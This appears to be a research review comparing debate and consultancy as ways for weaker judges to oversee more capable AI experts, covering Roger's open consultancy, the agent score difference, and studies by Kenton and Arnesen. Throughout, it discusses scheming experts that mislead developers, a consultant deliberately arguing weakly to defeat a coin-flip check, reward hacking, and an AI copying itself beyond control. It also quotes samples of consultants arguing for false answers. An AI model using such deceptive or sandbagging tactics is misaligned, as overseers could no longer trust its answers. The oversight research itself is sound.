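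In one failure, the question was why nobody in a small town knows a man called Haron Gorka. The correct answer is that he is a visitor from another star system, and the consultant had to argue that he was using a false name. It quoted the post office worker and the police, neither of whom had heard of him. The judge sensibly asked whether he could be using an alias because he was an interstellar visitor. The consultant replied that nothing in the text suggested the townspeople knew of any such visitor, which was irrelevant and drew attention away from a passage in which a character describes centuries of travel between stars. The judge then asked for evidence that the name was false. The consultant cited the post office worker and the police again, and the judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

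Another judge had more success with a question about why Conners is upset with his colleague Bridges. The consultant had to argue that a senator had told Conners off because of something Bridges did. It quoted Conners scolding Bridges for getting a senator's secretary drunk to obtain information, which seemed to support this answer. The judge pointed out that the answer required some communication from the senator and asked whether the story contained any. The consultant admitted that the text didn't specify a direct confrontation but said the context implied one. The judge gave the correct answer a probability of 85%.

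Both judges were suspicious and asked for the right thing. The second judge won largely because the consultant admitted the gap in its evidence, which a consultant rewarded only for winning would have no reason to do.

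## Objections to the coin flip: open consultancy and the agent score difference

In the experiments described so far, the researchers decided which answer the consultant would defend. A developer who wanted to learn something from an expert model would have no reason to do this, because it makes the expert use its knowledge to argue for the wrong answer on half the questions. Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that this makes assigned consultancy too weak a baseline, since debate could beat it without beating the best simple alternative.

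Roger's alternative is to let the expert choose its side. Roger argues that even a *scheming* model, which hides its own aims and would mislead its developers to serve them, can give right answers if developers train it to be as convincing as possible.

### How a dishonest expert could end up picking the truth

In training, the expert picks one of two answers and writes a justification. A less knowledgeable judge reads both and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. That estimate is the expert's reward, so the expert learns to pick the answer it can defend more convincingly. After training, developers take the expert's pick as the answer to a new question without consulting the judge, whereas in assigned consultancy they use the judge's verdict.

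Let *c_c* be the judge's confidence in the correct answer after hearing the expert's best case for it, and let *c_i* be the same for the incorrect answer. If the expert knows both values and wants reward, it picks the correct answer exactly when *c_c* > *c_i*, whether or not it cares about the truth. In the freighter captain example, the judge was 85% confident after the case for the correct answer and 65% confident after the case for the distractor. An open consultant would have picked the correct answer because it would have received more reward for defending it.

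If the cases for the two answers are equally convincing, assigning the expert's answer by coin flip is safer than letting the expert choose. A scheming expert loses no reward by choosing the wrong answer, so it can do so on every such question, while a coin flip keeps accuracy at 50%. Roger replies that a developer who knew the judge couldn't tell the cases apart should guess at random instead of consulting an AI. That helps only if the developer can recognise those questions.

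The judge also has to ignore that the expert chose its side. As the expert becomes more reliable, a judge might start to trust whatever it picks. The expert would then get the highest score every time, and further training couldn't change the expert. Roger therefore wants the judge to score each justification as if a coin flip had selected the answer. To train such a judge, developers would still use assigned consultancy on similar questions with known answers.

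Roger adds that open consultancy closely resembles ordinary RLHF, where the model also chooses what to claim. The resemblance isn't exact, because a reward model usually rewards qualities besides being convincing, and it may have memorised the true answers to some questions.

### Why one side might be better than two

Roger goes further and argues that open consultancy can sometimes beat debate. In one toy model, the judge's reactions are mostly noise. The case for the correct answer is slightly more convincing on average, but any single attempt may be much more or less convincing, and the expert can't predict which. An expert that wants the highest expected reward still picks the correct answer every time. A debate compares one attempt from each side, so its result is mostly determined by chance.

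Roger models the convincingness of the two cases as normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, centred on ε for the correct answer and −ε for the incorrect one, with ε much smaller than σ. If the two attempts vary independently, the correct side wins the debate with probability Φ(√2·ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When ε is a tenth of σ, this is about 56%. In an assigned consultancy, a judge who accepts any case above the midpoint is right about 54% of the time. The open consultant is right 100% of the time, because training has averaged out the noise.

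This result depends on the assumption that putting two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is. Roger calls this assumption unrealistic. In a real debate, each expert can respond to the other's case.

In another toy model, the judge reads only Spanish and the expert doesn't know this. Only a small fraction of the quotations are in Spanish, and in a debate the judge has to guess when a quotation is in another language. But because the judge can occasionally read one, defending the truth earns a slightly higher reward on average, so the open consultant always defends the truth.

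An open consultant can also work on the problem before choosing an answer. If a long calculation is the only way to tell whether a mathematical statement is true, an assigned consultant that shows its calculation will undermine its own case half the time. An open consultant can finish the calculation and defend whatever result it reaches.

### A worked comparison

The win rates used earlier show how far apart the two designs can be. Suppose that on 80% of questions the truth is easier to defend, with *p_c* = 0.8 and *p_i* = 0.6. On the other 20%, the falsehood is easier to defend, with *p_c* = 0.5 and *p_i* = 0.7. Assigned consultancy gives

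*a* = 0.8 × ½(0.8 + 0.4) + 0.2 × ½(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.48 + 0.08 = 56%

An open consultant that always picks the more convincing side is right on 80% of questions. The consultant is equally persuasive and the judge equally gullible in both designs.

Part of that gain comes from ignoring the judge's final verdict. If the judge decided the answer and reacted to each case as before, accuracy would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70%, because the judge would reject 20% of the correct picks and only 30% of the wrong ones.

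The next table applies the same method to different sets of questions. The second row reverses the shares of the two kinds of question. In the third, the truth is much easier to defend on 40% of questions (*p_c* = 0.9, *p_i* = 0.3), and the falsehood is slightly easier to defend on the other 60% (*p_c* = 0.6, *p_i* = 0.7).

| Questions | Truth is easier on | Assigned consultancy | Open consultancy |
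|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80% | 56% | 80% |
| Shares reversed | 20% | 44% | 20% |
| Wide margin for truth, narrow margin for falsehood | 40% | 59% | 40% |

When falsehood is usually easier to defend, the open consultant does worse than the assigned one, because it argues for the errors the judge is most likely to accept. The third row has the highest assigned accuracy in the table, yet an open consultant would be wrong on most questions, which makes open performance hard to predict from assigned accuracy. Assigned accuracy depends on how much easier the truth is to defend on average, while open accuracy depends on how often it is easier.

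The published averages therefore can't show whether open consultancy would have worked on the QuALITY stories. Correct consultants did have the higher win rate in both studies described above, which is encouraging. Roger cites the results of Khan and colleagues as evidence that the truth was usually easier to defend, even though selecting more persuasive arguments narrowed the gap between the win rates. The gap can shrink in percentage points while the ratio of the odds grows. If *p_c* rises from 80% to 98% and *p_i* from 50% to 90%, the gap falls from 30 points to eight, but the ratio of the odds rises from 4 to about 5.4. Roger expected more selection to have a similar effect.

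Before anyone had run the experiment, Roger gave a 70% probability that a trained open consultant would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY. Roger gave a 50% probability for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in a version where the expert reasons before choosing.

### An expert that would rather deceive

The calculation assumes that the expert wants reward above all. An expert that cared more about deceiving its developers could pick the wrong answer every time, which would reduce accuracy to zero. In the original example, it would earn less reward this way, because always defending the falsehood succeeds 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7), while picking the more convincing side succeeds 78% of the time. Roger relies on that 16-point difference to train the deception away.

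Roger lists several ways the training could fail, all of which also apply to debate. A model might do irreversible damage with a few wrong answers before training corrects it. It might also avoid trying the honest arguments that would have earned more reward, so training would have nothing better to reinforce. A sufficiently persuasive model might defend false answers just as well as true ones, as in the tie case.

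Assigning the answer by coin flip doesn't fully protect against a deceptive consultant either, because the consultant can argue weakly whenever it is assigned the right answer. In the original example, lowering its average *p_c* from 74% to 62% this way would make its win rates for right and wrong answers equal and reduce the judge's accuracy to 50%.

Roger later described an experiment that would address these doubts. Researchers would let a consultant pick its own side, train it to be as convincing as possible, and see whether it learns to defend answers it believes are wrong because it can more easily convince the judge of them. A stricter version would add a small bonus for giving bad answers. If the consultant still stayed honest, developers could be more confident that the reward was pushing it towards the truth and that they hadn't just been lucky.

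Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to convince a weaker judge of its own solutions to mathematics problems. Its accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising, so the most rewarded answer was not reliably the correct one. When they instructed the model to answer wrongly, training overrode the instruction. They call this prompt a relatively mild test, since a learned aim might be harder to override than an instruction.

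### Replies from the researchers who used the coin flip

Julian Michael and Akbir Khan, who led the two studies described above, answered Roger in the comments under the post. Michael said the 50/50 split was there to compare methods of supervision, and that he, at least, had not meant assigned consultancy as a practical way to get answers. Without the split, a judge could score well just by deferring to a model that is usually right.

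A high starting accuracy also leaves less information for any method to add, which makes differences between methods smaller and harder to detect. A judge who starts at 50/50 is missing one bit of information about the answer, while one who rightly starts at 90% is missing only about 0.47 bits. Michael added that human judges might find it harder to stay calibrated, and that researchers hadn't yet got debate training to work, so they had no obvious way to assign a starting probability to a debater's answer.

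He also thought Roger's comparison was uneven, because a model trained on debates would learn to choose its answer too. It would pick the answer most likely to win and debate it against the next most likely, and he thought open consultancy should be compared with this kind of debate. Roger agreed that debate used this way would gain the same benefits, and accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for researchers trying to make debate work. But Roger still thought assigned consultancy was the wrong comparison for someone asking how best to use an untrusted expert.

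Michael expected the two approaches to converge somewhat in practice. Once a model becomes fairly trustworthy, judges may stop paying attention, so developers would need to concentrate supervision on the questions it gets wrong. That would move the odds that the model is arguing for the right answer back towards 50/50 on the supervised questions.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, note that the coin flip also gives an experiment equal statistical power to detect differences when the model is right and when it is wrong. But they add that it can't test whether knowing the model's own answer biases a judge, because the consultant argues for an assigned answer rather than giving its own.

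Khan's more fundamental objection was that Roger's condition treats convincingness as a property of the argument, when the same argument can be more or less convincing depending on whether someone answers it. Khan said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of three is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who isn't a mathematician might accept either one in a consultancy. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them, so the two sides' chances of winning add up to 100%. That constraint doesn't apply in consultancy, and Khan saw no reason to expect the truth to be more convincing there. On questions where the truth isn't more convincing, he preferred assigned consultancy, because a scheming expert who could choose which answer to defend would mislead the judge at every opportunity.

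Forcing the judge to choose doesn't favour the truth by itself. Imagine a judge who reads both cases, reacts to each exactly as in a consultancy, and flips a coin if both or neither are persuasive. If the two reactions are independent, the probability of a correct verdict is

*p_c*(1 − *p_i*) + ½[*p_c* *p_i* + (1 − *p_c*)(1 − *p_i*)] = ½ + ½(*p_c* − *p_i*)

That is the formula for assigned consultancy. To do better, a judge has to compare the strength of the two cases or learn from the experts' replies to each other. Khan's argument depends on that comparison helping the judge find the correct answer, and the results on QuALITY suggest that it did.

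The same results count against the other half of the objection. Correct consultants had a large advantage in Khan's study, where their win rate with human judges was 56 percentage points higher than that of incorrect consultants. However, those judges could rely on verified quotations, and a judge facing a false proof by a much better mathematician would have no equivalent check.

Roger conceded that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable models, especially if they gained little from reasoning before choosing, because the interaction between arguments often matters. Roger thought experiments were needed to find out when this starts to happen and on which tasks. Roger also changed the post's description of open consultancy from "always" to "usually" more effective than assigned consultancy.

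Elasky and colleagues later chose open consultancy as their main baseline because "forced false advocacy" puts an assigned consultant at a disadvantage. But they and others let an existing model pick its side without training it to convince the judge. Recchia and colleagues point out that Roger considered this training important for a strong baseline.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

Letting the consultant choose which answer to defend creates a measurement problem, because the result then depends on how honest today's models are. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with OpenTrust, a protocol in which the expert picks any answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer over 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score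 over 90% without any oversight.

They also object to the usual baselines. A judge with no expert has less information than a judge in a debate, so debate can do better just by supplying more. Assigned consultancy supplies some information, but half the time the judge hears only the wrong side. They argue that beating this baseline only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time.

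Their alternative, the *agent score difference*, compares what the expert earns by arguing for the truth with what it earns by arguing for the falsehood:

ASD = log *p*_⊤ − log *p*_⊥

Here *p*_⊤ is the judge's probability for the true answer after an expert has argued for it, and *p*_⊥ is the judge's probability for the false answer after an expert has argued for that. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to one. If *p*_⊤ is 0.8 and *p*_⊥ is 0.6, the agent score difference is about 0.29, using natural logarithms. A positive difference means that an expert scores higher by arguing for the true answer. On a single question, this is equivalent to Roger's condition, *c_c* > *c_i*.

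The measure is closer to accuracy under a coin flip than it looks. Suppose the expert simply gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Its average reward is *p_c* when it defends the truth and *p_i* when it defends the falsehood, so

ASD = *p_c* − *p_i* = 2*a* − 1

The last step follows from *a* = ½ + ½(*p_c* − *p_i*). The 54% accuracy of Khan and colleagues' model judge corresponds to an agent score difference of 0.08, and the 78% accuracy of their human judges to 0.56. The same rule holds for debate between two copies of a model, because the honest debater wins with probability *a* and the dishonest one with probability 1 − *a*. With this reward, the agent score difference and coin-flip accuracy always rank protocols in the same order.

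The OpenTrust example is therefore an objection to accuracy as a metric only when the expert chooses its answer. If a coin flip assigns the answer, a judge who always believes the expert scores 50%, which corresponds to an agent score difference of zero.

### What a logarithmic reward changes

The difference between the logarithms of two probabilities depends on their ratio, so the same gap between the probabilities counts for more when the judge is sceptical. In each of these invented cases, a win-or-lose reward would give the same score if the judge sided with the expert at the rates shown.

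| Truthful expert | Lying expert | Difference | Difference in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.10 |

The choice of reward can also change which answer an expert should defend. Suppose the case for the truth leaves half the judges 99% confident in it and the other half only 10% confident, while the case for the falsehood leaves every judge 50% confident in the falsehood. If the reward is the judge's probability for the defended answer, defending the truth earns 0.545 on average and defending the falsehood earns 0.5. If the reward is the logarithm of that probability, the averages are −1.16 and −0.69, because the logarithm heavily penalises the 10% judgments. A reward-seeking expert would then defend the falsehood, although the case for the truth is more convincing on average.

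As the judge's probability approaches zero, the logarithm falls without limit. To avoid infinite scores, Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a probability. Their formula is

ASD = −|(*p*_⊤, *p*_⊥) − (1, 0)|² + |(*p*_⊤, *p*_⊥) − (0, 1)|²

The squared terms cancel, leaving 2(*p*_⊤ − *p*_⊥). This is twice the win-or-lose version, with the judge's confidence in place of the share of sessions won.

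### Consultancy on school mathematics

Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong answer to each problem. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the experts were two Claude models, with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. The last column below shows each score converted into the average probability the judge gave to the correct answer, assuming the results follow the formula above.

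| Condition | Agent score difference | Average probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.235 | 81% |
| One argument, no questions | 1.229 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 | 57% to 59% |
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 | 84% to 86% |

On QuALITY, the judge had almost no information before consultancy began. Here the judge could solve most of the problems alone, and consultancy made it much less accurate. Debate made it only a few points more accurate than it was alone.

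When the judge saw a single argument and could ask no questions, a setup the researchers treat as a simple model of RLHF, its performance stayed about the same. They conclude that talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. If so, questioning had the opposite effect from the one Michael and colleagues expected when they cited it as a reason to consider consultancy a stronger baseline.

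But the instructions also differed. The researchers told consultants that their arguments didn't have to be correct and that their "sole goal" was to convince the judge. Experts who gave a single argument got the debaters' prompt, in which the researchers asked them to argue as well as they could and mentioned an opponent who would do the same. Some of the damage could come from the consultants' instructions. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to give both groups the same prompt.

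Sudhir and colleagues also use the score difference to predict how often an expert would choose the truth if free to pick a side. They give the probability as *e*^(ASD/β) / (1 + *e*^(ASD/β)), where β controls how closely the expert follows its incentives. When β is zero, the expert always picks the side that scores higher, like Roger's open consultant. As β grows without limit, its choice approaches random, as in assigned consultancy. At β = 1, the formula gives 59% for the highest consultancy score in the table and 81% for the highest debate score.

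These predictions use averages, so they can miss a minority of questions on which an AI scores higher by lying. Sudhir and colleagues suggest also looking at the worst score differences, because a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge might let an AI copy itself beyond its developers' control.

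## Nine tasks with assigned and self-chosen answers: Kenton et al., 2024

The early comparisons of debate and consultancy mostly used stories from QuALITY that were hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared the two methods on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each, to see whether the result held beyond QuALITY. Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest model in the study, was the consultant and both debaters. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small model with downloadable weights), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5.

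### What the judge can see

On three "extractive" tasks, only the expert sees an article containing the answer. On five "closed" tasks, the expert and the judge both see only the question. The last task adds images that both can see.

| Task | Questions | What only the expert sees |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Science-fiction stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
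| GPQA, extractive version | Graduate-level science | An expert's explanation of the correct answer |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Nothing |
| MMLU | High-school and college subjects | Nothing |
| GSM8KQA | School mathematics, as a choice between two short programs | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA | Logic puzzles, as a choice between two chains of reasoning | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that tend to draw out common falsehoods | Nothing |
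| MMMU | College-level questions with images | Nothing |

On the closed tasks, the expert's only advantage is that it knows more or reasons better. An incorrect consultant can't leave out the decisive passage, which was its best tactic on QuALITY. In a PrOntoQA puzzle, for example, the researchers made the false chain of reasoning by swapping "is" and "is not" in a correct one, and a careful judge could find the error without help.

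That makes consultancy a riskier thing to offer the judge. Let *u* be the judge's accuracy when it answers alone. Assigned consultancy improves on this only if ½(*p_c* + 1 − *p_i*) is greater than *u*, which means that

*p_i* < *p_c* + 1 − 2*u*

| Accuracy alone, *u* | Highest tolerable *p_i* if *p_c* is 100% | Highest tolerable *p_i* if *p_c* is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 90% |
| 70% | 60% | 50% |
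| 80% | 40% | 30% |
| 90% | 20% | 10% |

A judge who is right 50% of the time without help gains accuracy from any consultant that is more convincing when it argues for the correct answer. A judge who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most ten percentage points from a correct consultant and lose as many as 90 to an incorrect one. This judge should also be harder to fool, so accuracy won't necessarily fall, but it will rise only if the consultant is unconvincing when it argues for the wrong answer.

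### Worse than no help at all

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. How either method compared with the judge answering alone depended on the task and the judge.

| Judge | Extractive tasks | Closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better than answering alone | Answering alone beat debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate beat answering alone | Debate beat answering alone (*p* = 0.037) |
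| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate beat answering alone | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate beat answering alone | Answering alone beat debate |

On the closed tasks, at least two of the four judges were less accurate with a consultant than with no help. Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 were most accurate alone, less accurate with a debate, and least accurate with a consultant. These orderings are not enough to tell whether the consultant helped or harmed GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0.

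On the image task, where Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only judge, Kenton and colleagues describe consultancy as significantly worse than both debate and the unaided judge. However, their appendix excludes this task from the significant differences between debate and consultancy. The task has 128 questions, so an accuracy of about 70% has a margin of error of about eight points. Debate and the unaided judge didn't differ significantly (*p* = 0.11).

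Sudhir and colleagues later found a similar harm on school mathematics.

The researchers consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges on the closed tasks. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit much from either method, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging a copy of itself, so it was no less capable than the model it judged. Of the two most informative judges, one showed a small gain from debate and the other showed no significant difference. The gain is one of four such comparisons and wouldn't be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

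On the extractive tasks, every judge did best when it could read the article. Even Gemma 7B did better with the article than with a stronger model's arguments about it.

### Why an opponent added less

In a QuALITY debate, an opponent can quote the passage that a consultant would have hidden. Closed tasks have no such passage, so the judge has to recognise which argument is sound.

Kenton and colleagues read 24 closed-task debates in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the dishonest debater's case. The TruthfulQA mistakes were more varied. In six of the 12, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater found a reading that suited its answer.

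The researchers suspect that training is part of the reason. Developers tune language models to answer questions directly, and choose between tuning methods using tests in that format, so judging an argument is a less familiar task. The researchers propose training judges on debates to test this explanation. Unfamiliarity with judging arguments would also affect judges in consultancy.

Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy. The researchers guess that a weak judge's own reasoning leads it to disregard better reasoning from the expert.

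### Differences in the set-up

The instructions came mostly from Khan and colleagues, but every consultant and debater could write 150 words per turn. Over three rounds, a judge could therefore read up to 900 words of argument in a debate and 450 in a consultancy, whereas the earlier studies had kept the amounts about equal.

The debaters also had the benefit of selection. They wrote four drafts of each argument, and Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the most persuasive.

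Neither advantage seems to explain debate's lead. Cutting both methods from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy, so the volume of argument apparently mattered little. Limiting debaters to one draft didn't substantially reduce accuracy either. The researchers call both results mildly negative signs for debate, because best-of-N is meant to stand in for training, and more rounds should give an honest debater more chances to expose a lie. They didn't vary the number of drafts for consultants, so we can't tell from this study whether Khan and colleagues' finding about selected consultants extends beyond QuALITY.

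In a one-round consultancy, the judge reads one argument and gives its verdict without asking anything, while in three rounds it asks two questions. If talking to a consultant made a judge much easier to manipulate, as Sudhir and colleagues concluded, the three-round version should have been clearly worse, but it was not. The consultants here had the same basic instructions at both lengths, which makes it more plausible that the different prompts caused much of the damage in Sudhir and colleagues' experiment. This is only suggestive, because the models and tasks also differed.

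In one published consultancy, questioning helps the judge reject the consultant's answer without a text to check. The question, from TruthfulQA, is when an AI first beat a professional at the board game Go, and the consultant has to argue for 1996 instead of the listed answer, 2016. The judge asks for the program's name, the player's name and a source. The consultant names a program, Handtalk, but no opponent, and retreats to a vaguer claim about the 1990s. When the judge points this out, the consultant says that records from the period are hard to find, and the judge chooses 2016.

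The judge's explanation cites the evasions, but the judge was also Gemini Pro 1.5 and may have learned about the famous 2016 AlphaGo match in training. The consultant was also strangely restrained. No software checks factual claims on this task, so the consultant could have invented a player and a tournament. The researchers acknowledge that honesty training may make models worse at arguing the dishonest side, and they suggest repeating the study with models trained only to be helpful.

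### A weak baseline, by the researchers' own account

Kenton and colleagues find it encouraging that debate beat consultancy, but they say consultancy is probably "a weak baseline to beat", because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. As strong evidence for debate, they would want judges to do significantly better with it than unaided, and ideally as well as judges who can read the article. They write that they saw neither. Their statement that debate was not significantly better than the unaided judge must refer to the tasks as a whole, since debate did beat most unaided judges on the extractive tasks.

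The judge's unaided accuracy is the right standard for the closed tasks. When a consultant randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer lowers the judge's accuracy below that level, debate can beat consultancy just by lowering it less. This happened with Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge, so a developer would have done better to use neither method.

### The consultant's own answer

The study also contains the first measurements of open consultancy, the variant Roger had proposed. Kenton and colleagues took these from consultancies they had already run, two for each question. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly, with the article if there was one, and treated its reply as the consultant's choice. They then kept the consultancy in which the consultant had argued for that answer.

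This makes the comparison easy to run and uses the same arguments in both conditions. The experiment measures what happens when a model argues for what it already believes, but the consultant never chose a side in the session. It was assigned a side that happened to match its own answer, and the judge was still told that the consultant might be arguing for either answer. Roger had proposed training the consultant to be convincing, but no one did so here.

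Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly on 88% of questions in the extractive tasks, 84% in the closed tasks and 71% in the image task. The judges were about as convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones, so their accuracy was high when the consultant was right and low when it was wrong. Using such verdicts as a training reward could reinforce the model's errors.

The researchers relabelled their debates in the same way, marking as the "protagonist" the debater whose side matched the model's own answer. Judges agreed with the protagonist somewhat less often than with the consultant when the answer being argued for was right, and much less often when it was wrong. But the consultant was usually right, so judges who deferred to it usually were too, and overall accuracy was still higher in open consultancy on the extractive tasks. On the closed and image tasks, the two methods were about equal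 for the strongest judge, while the weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

### Why its mistakes were so convincing

Correct consultants were about equally persuasive in the open and assigned conditions, but incorrect ones were more persuasive in the open condition. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the questions Gemini Pro 1.5 gets wrong are harder than average, while the coin flip in the assigned condition assigns wrong answers on easy and hard questions alike.

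Suppose, with invented numbers for the closed tasks, that a false case succeeds 45% of the time on questions the consultant would have answered correctly and 85% of the time on those it would have got wrong. Assigned consultancy mixes the two kinds of question and gives

*p_i* = 0.84 × 45% + 0.16 × 85% = 51%

Open consultancy keeps only the second kind, so its *p_i* is 85%, even though the consultant is no better at lying. The assigned average mostly measures how well the judge resists a model arguing against its own answer, and captures little of how the judge handles that model's honest mistakes. On a closed task, a question that misleads Gemini Pro 1.5 is likely to mislead a weaker judge as well, even before the argument starts.

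The percentages imply a modest number of wrong choices, on about 46 questions across the extractive tasks, 102 across the closed tasks and 37 in the image task.

### Would it have been better to trust the consultant?

In a discussion of the paper's first version, Roger noted that on closed tasks, judges weaker than Gemini Pro 1.5 did about as well with an open consultant as they did alone, even though they would have been more accurate if they had accepted whatever answer it argued for. The judges' suspicion seemed to cancel the benefit of having a better-informed consultant.

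The comment led the researchers to find an error in their filtering code. They had selected the consultancies using the weak judge's own answer to each question instead of the consultant's. As a result, the supposed open consultant had been arguing for the answer the judge already had, which would explain why it added so little.

Kenton and colleagues published revised plots in July 2024. The correction raised weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy to roughly the level Gemini Pro 1.5 reached by answering the questions itself. The second version of the preprint contains the corrected results, as does the paper they presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year. The first version's figures for open consultancy and open debate shouldn't be used.

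The correction closed most of the gap that Roger had seen, but the underlying point survives. If the consultant chooses correctly with frequency *q*, accepting its every choice gives an accuracy of *q*. A judge who sometimes disagrees loses accuracy by rejecting right choices and gains it by rejecting wrong ones. The judge beats plain trust only if

(1 − *p_i*) / (1 − *p_c*) > *q* / (1 − *q*)

| Task type | Consultant right, *q* | How many times as often the judge must reject wrong choices as right ones |
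|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 88% | 7.3 |
| Closed | 84% | 5.3 |
| Images | 71% | 2.4 |

A judge who is equally convinced by right and wrong choices has a ratio of one, and cannot be more accurate than a consultant who is right more than half the time. If such a judge agreed with 90% of all choices on the closed tasks, its accuracy would be 77%, compared with 84% from always trusting the consultant. The people in Michael and colleagues' study rejected incorrect human consultants about five times as often as correct ones, which would be just short of the ratio needed on the closed tasks.

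Trusting the consultant was a good policy here only because Gemini Pro 1.5 gave its honest answer when asked. The judges could not have known it was a good policy, because their instructions said the consultant might argue for either side.

The researchers replied to Roger that they still cared about the judge's verdict, because it is the feedback a consultant would receive in training. Roger wasn't surprised that open consultancy failed to catch the consultant's errors. He regarded open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, which can't correct a false belief.

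The results also don't refute Roger's argument about training. They compare the judge's reaction to right choices on some questions with its reaction to wrong choices on other, probably harder, questions. Roger's condition is about whether the judge would have been more convinced by the case for the other answer to the same question. For every wrong choice, the consultancy that the filter discarded contains that case, but the published averages don't pair the two.

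## Consultants trained against a judge: Arnesen et al., 2024

Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive by choosing among arguments that a model produced. RLHF changes the model itself, so it could teach a consultant tactics that would never appear in sixteen drafts from the original model. Arnesen and colleagues tested this by training one language model to win consultancies and another to win debates, and measuring how the training affected the judge's accuracy.

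### An earlier attempt with Claude 2

The closest precursor is Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023). Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning to train Anthropic's Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. The model wrote one argument for each answer without seeing the argument for the other. The judge, another version of Claude 2, read both and chose an answer. The more strongly the judge preferred an answer, the larger the reward for the argument defending it and the larger the penalty for the opposing one.

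In the first experiments the judge stayed fixed, and the model learned a stock opening that worked well on this judge. It began its case for the wrong answer by admitting that the right one might seem correct at first. The problem went away when Radhakrishnan trained the judge alongside the debater, using the known answers to the training questions.

On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy then rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions but given no arguments, stayed at about 67%. Bowman put the debaters' improvement at about 100 Elo points, enough to beat the original version in about 64% of debates. But Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, so most of the gain probably came from training the judge. The experiment also had no consultancy condition for comparison.

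### A judge that starts near 50/50

Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge first and then kept it fixed. The off-the-shelf GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time and gave overconfident probabilities, which would have made a poor reward signal. Michael, a co-author, said in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the model judge in Khan and colleagues' study agreed with its consultants about 90% of the time. At that rate, accuracy can't exceed 60%, however good the arguments for the truth become.

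The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo to predict the human judges' verdicts and confidence in 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the two earlier studies. Roughly 10% of those verdicts may have been wrong, so the model may have learned to copy human mistakes as well. To measure the model's own confidence, the researchers switched from the percentage it wrote down to the probability it gave each side's name when announcing the winner, which was better calibrated.

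The judge's instructions mentioned the even split between right and wrong answers, and told the judge to "reason from absence". If a consultant defending the correct answer would have had stronger arguments, the judge should conclude that this consultant was defending the wrong one. The judge read two speeches and gave a verdict. It couldn't ask questions, unlike the human judges in the 2023 study.

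### Training on pairs of speeches

The consultant started as Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta with downloadable weights, in a version adapted to read texts as long as the QuALITY stories. Before further training, it wrote courtroom speeches addressed to "ladies and gentlemen of the jury", and the published examples contain no quotations from the story. The researchers first fine-tuned it to imitate 2,530 consultant speeches from the earlier studies, mixing in general instruction-following examples so that it wouldn't lose its other abilities.

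The second stage used modified direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, a model writes two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred response more likely. Here both responses were speeches defending the same answer, so the consultant couldn't do better by changing sides, and the comparison gave no information about which answer was correct.

A speech's score was the judge's expected confidence in the consultant's answer at the end of the session. To estimate it, the researchers had the consultant write two opening speeches and then two possible second speeches after each opening, which gave four complete transcripts for the judge to score. They call these branching rollouts. Suppose the consultant has to argue that Captain Orsk turned back for the ore (the numbers are invented):

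| Opening speech | Second speech | Judge's final confidence in the ore | Score for the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1a | 40% | 45% |
| 1 | 1b | 50% | |
| 2 | 2a | 55% | 60% |
| 2 | 2b | 65% | |

An opening's score is the average over the two transcripts that contain it. The four transcripts produce three training pairs: opening 1 against opening 2, speech 1a against 1b, and speech 2a against 2b.

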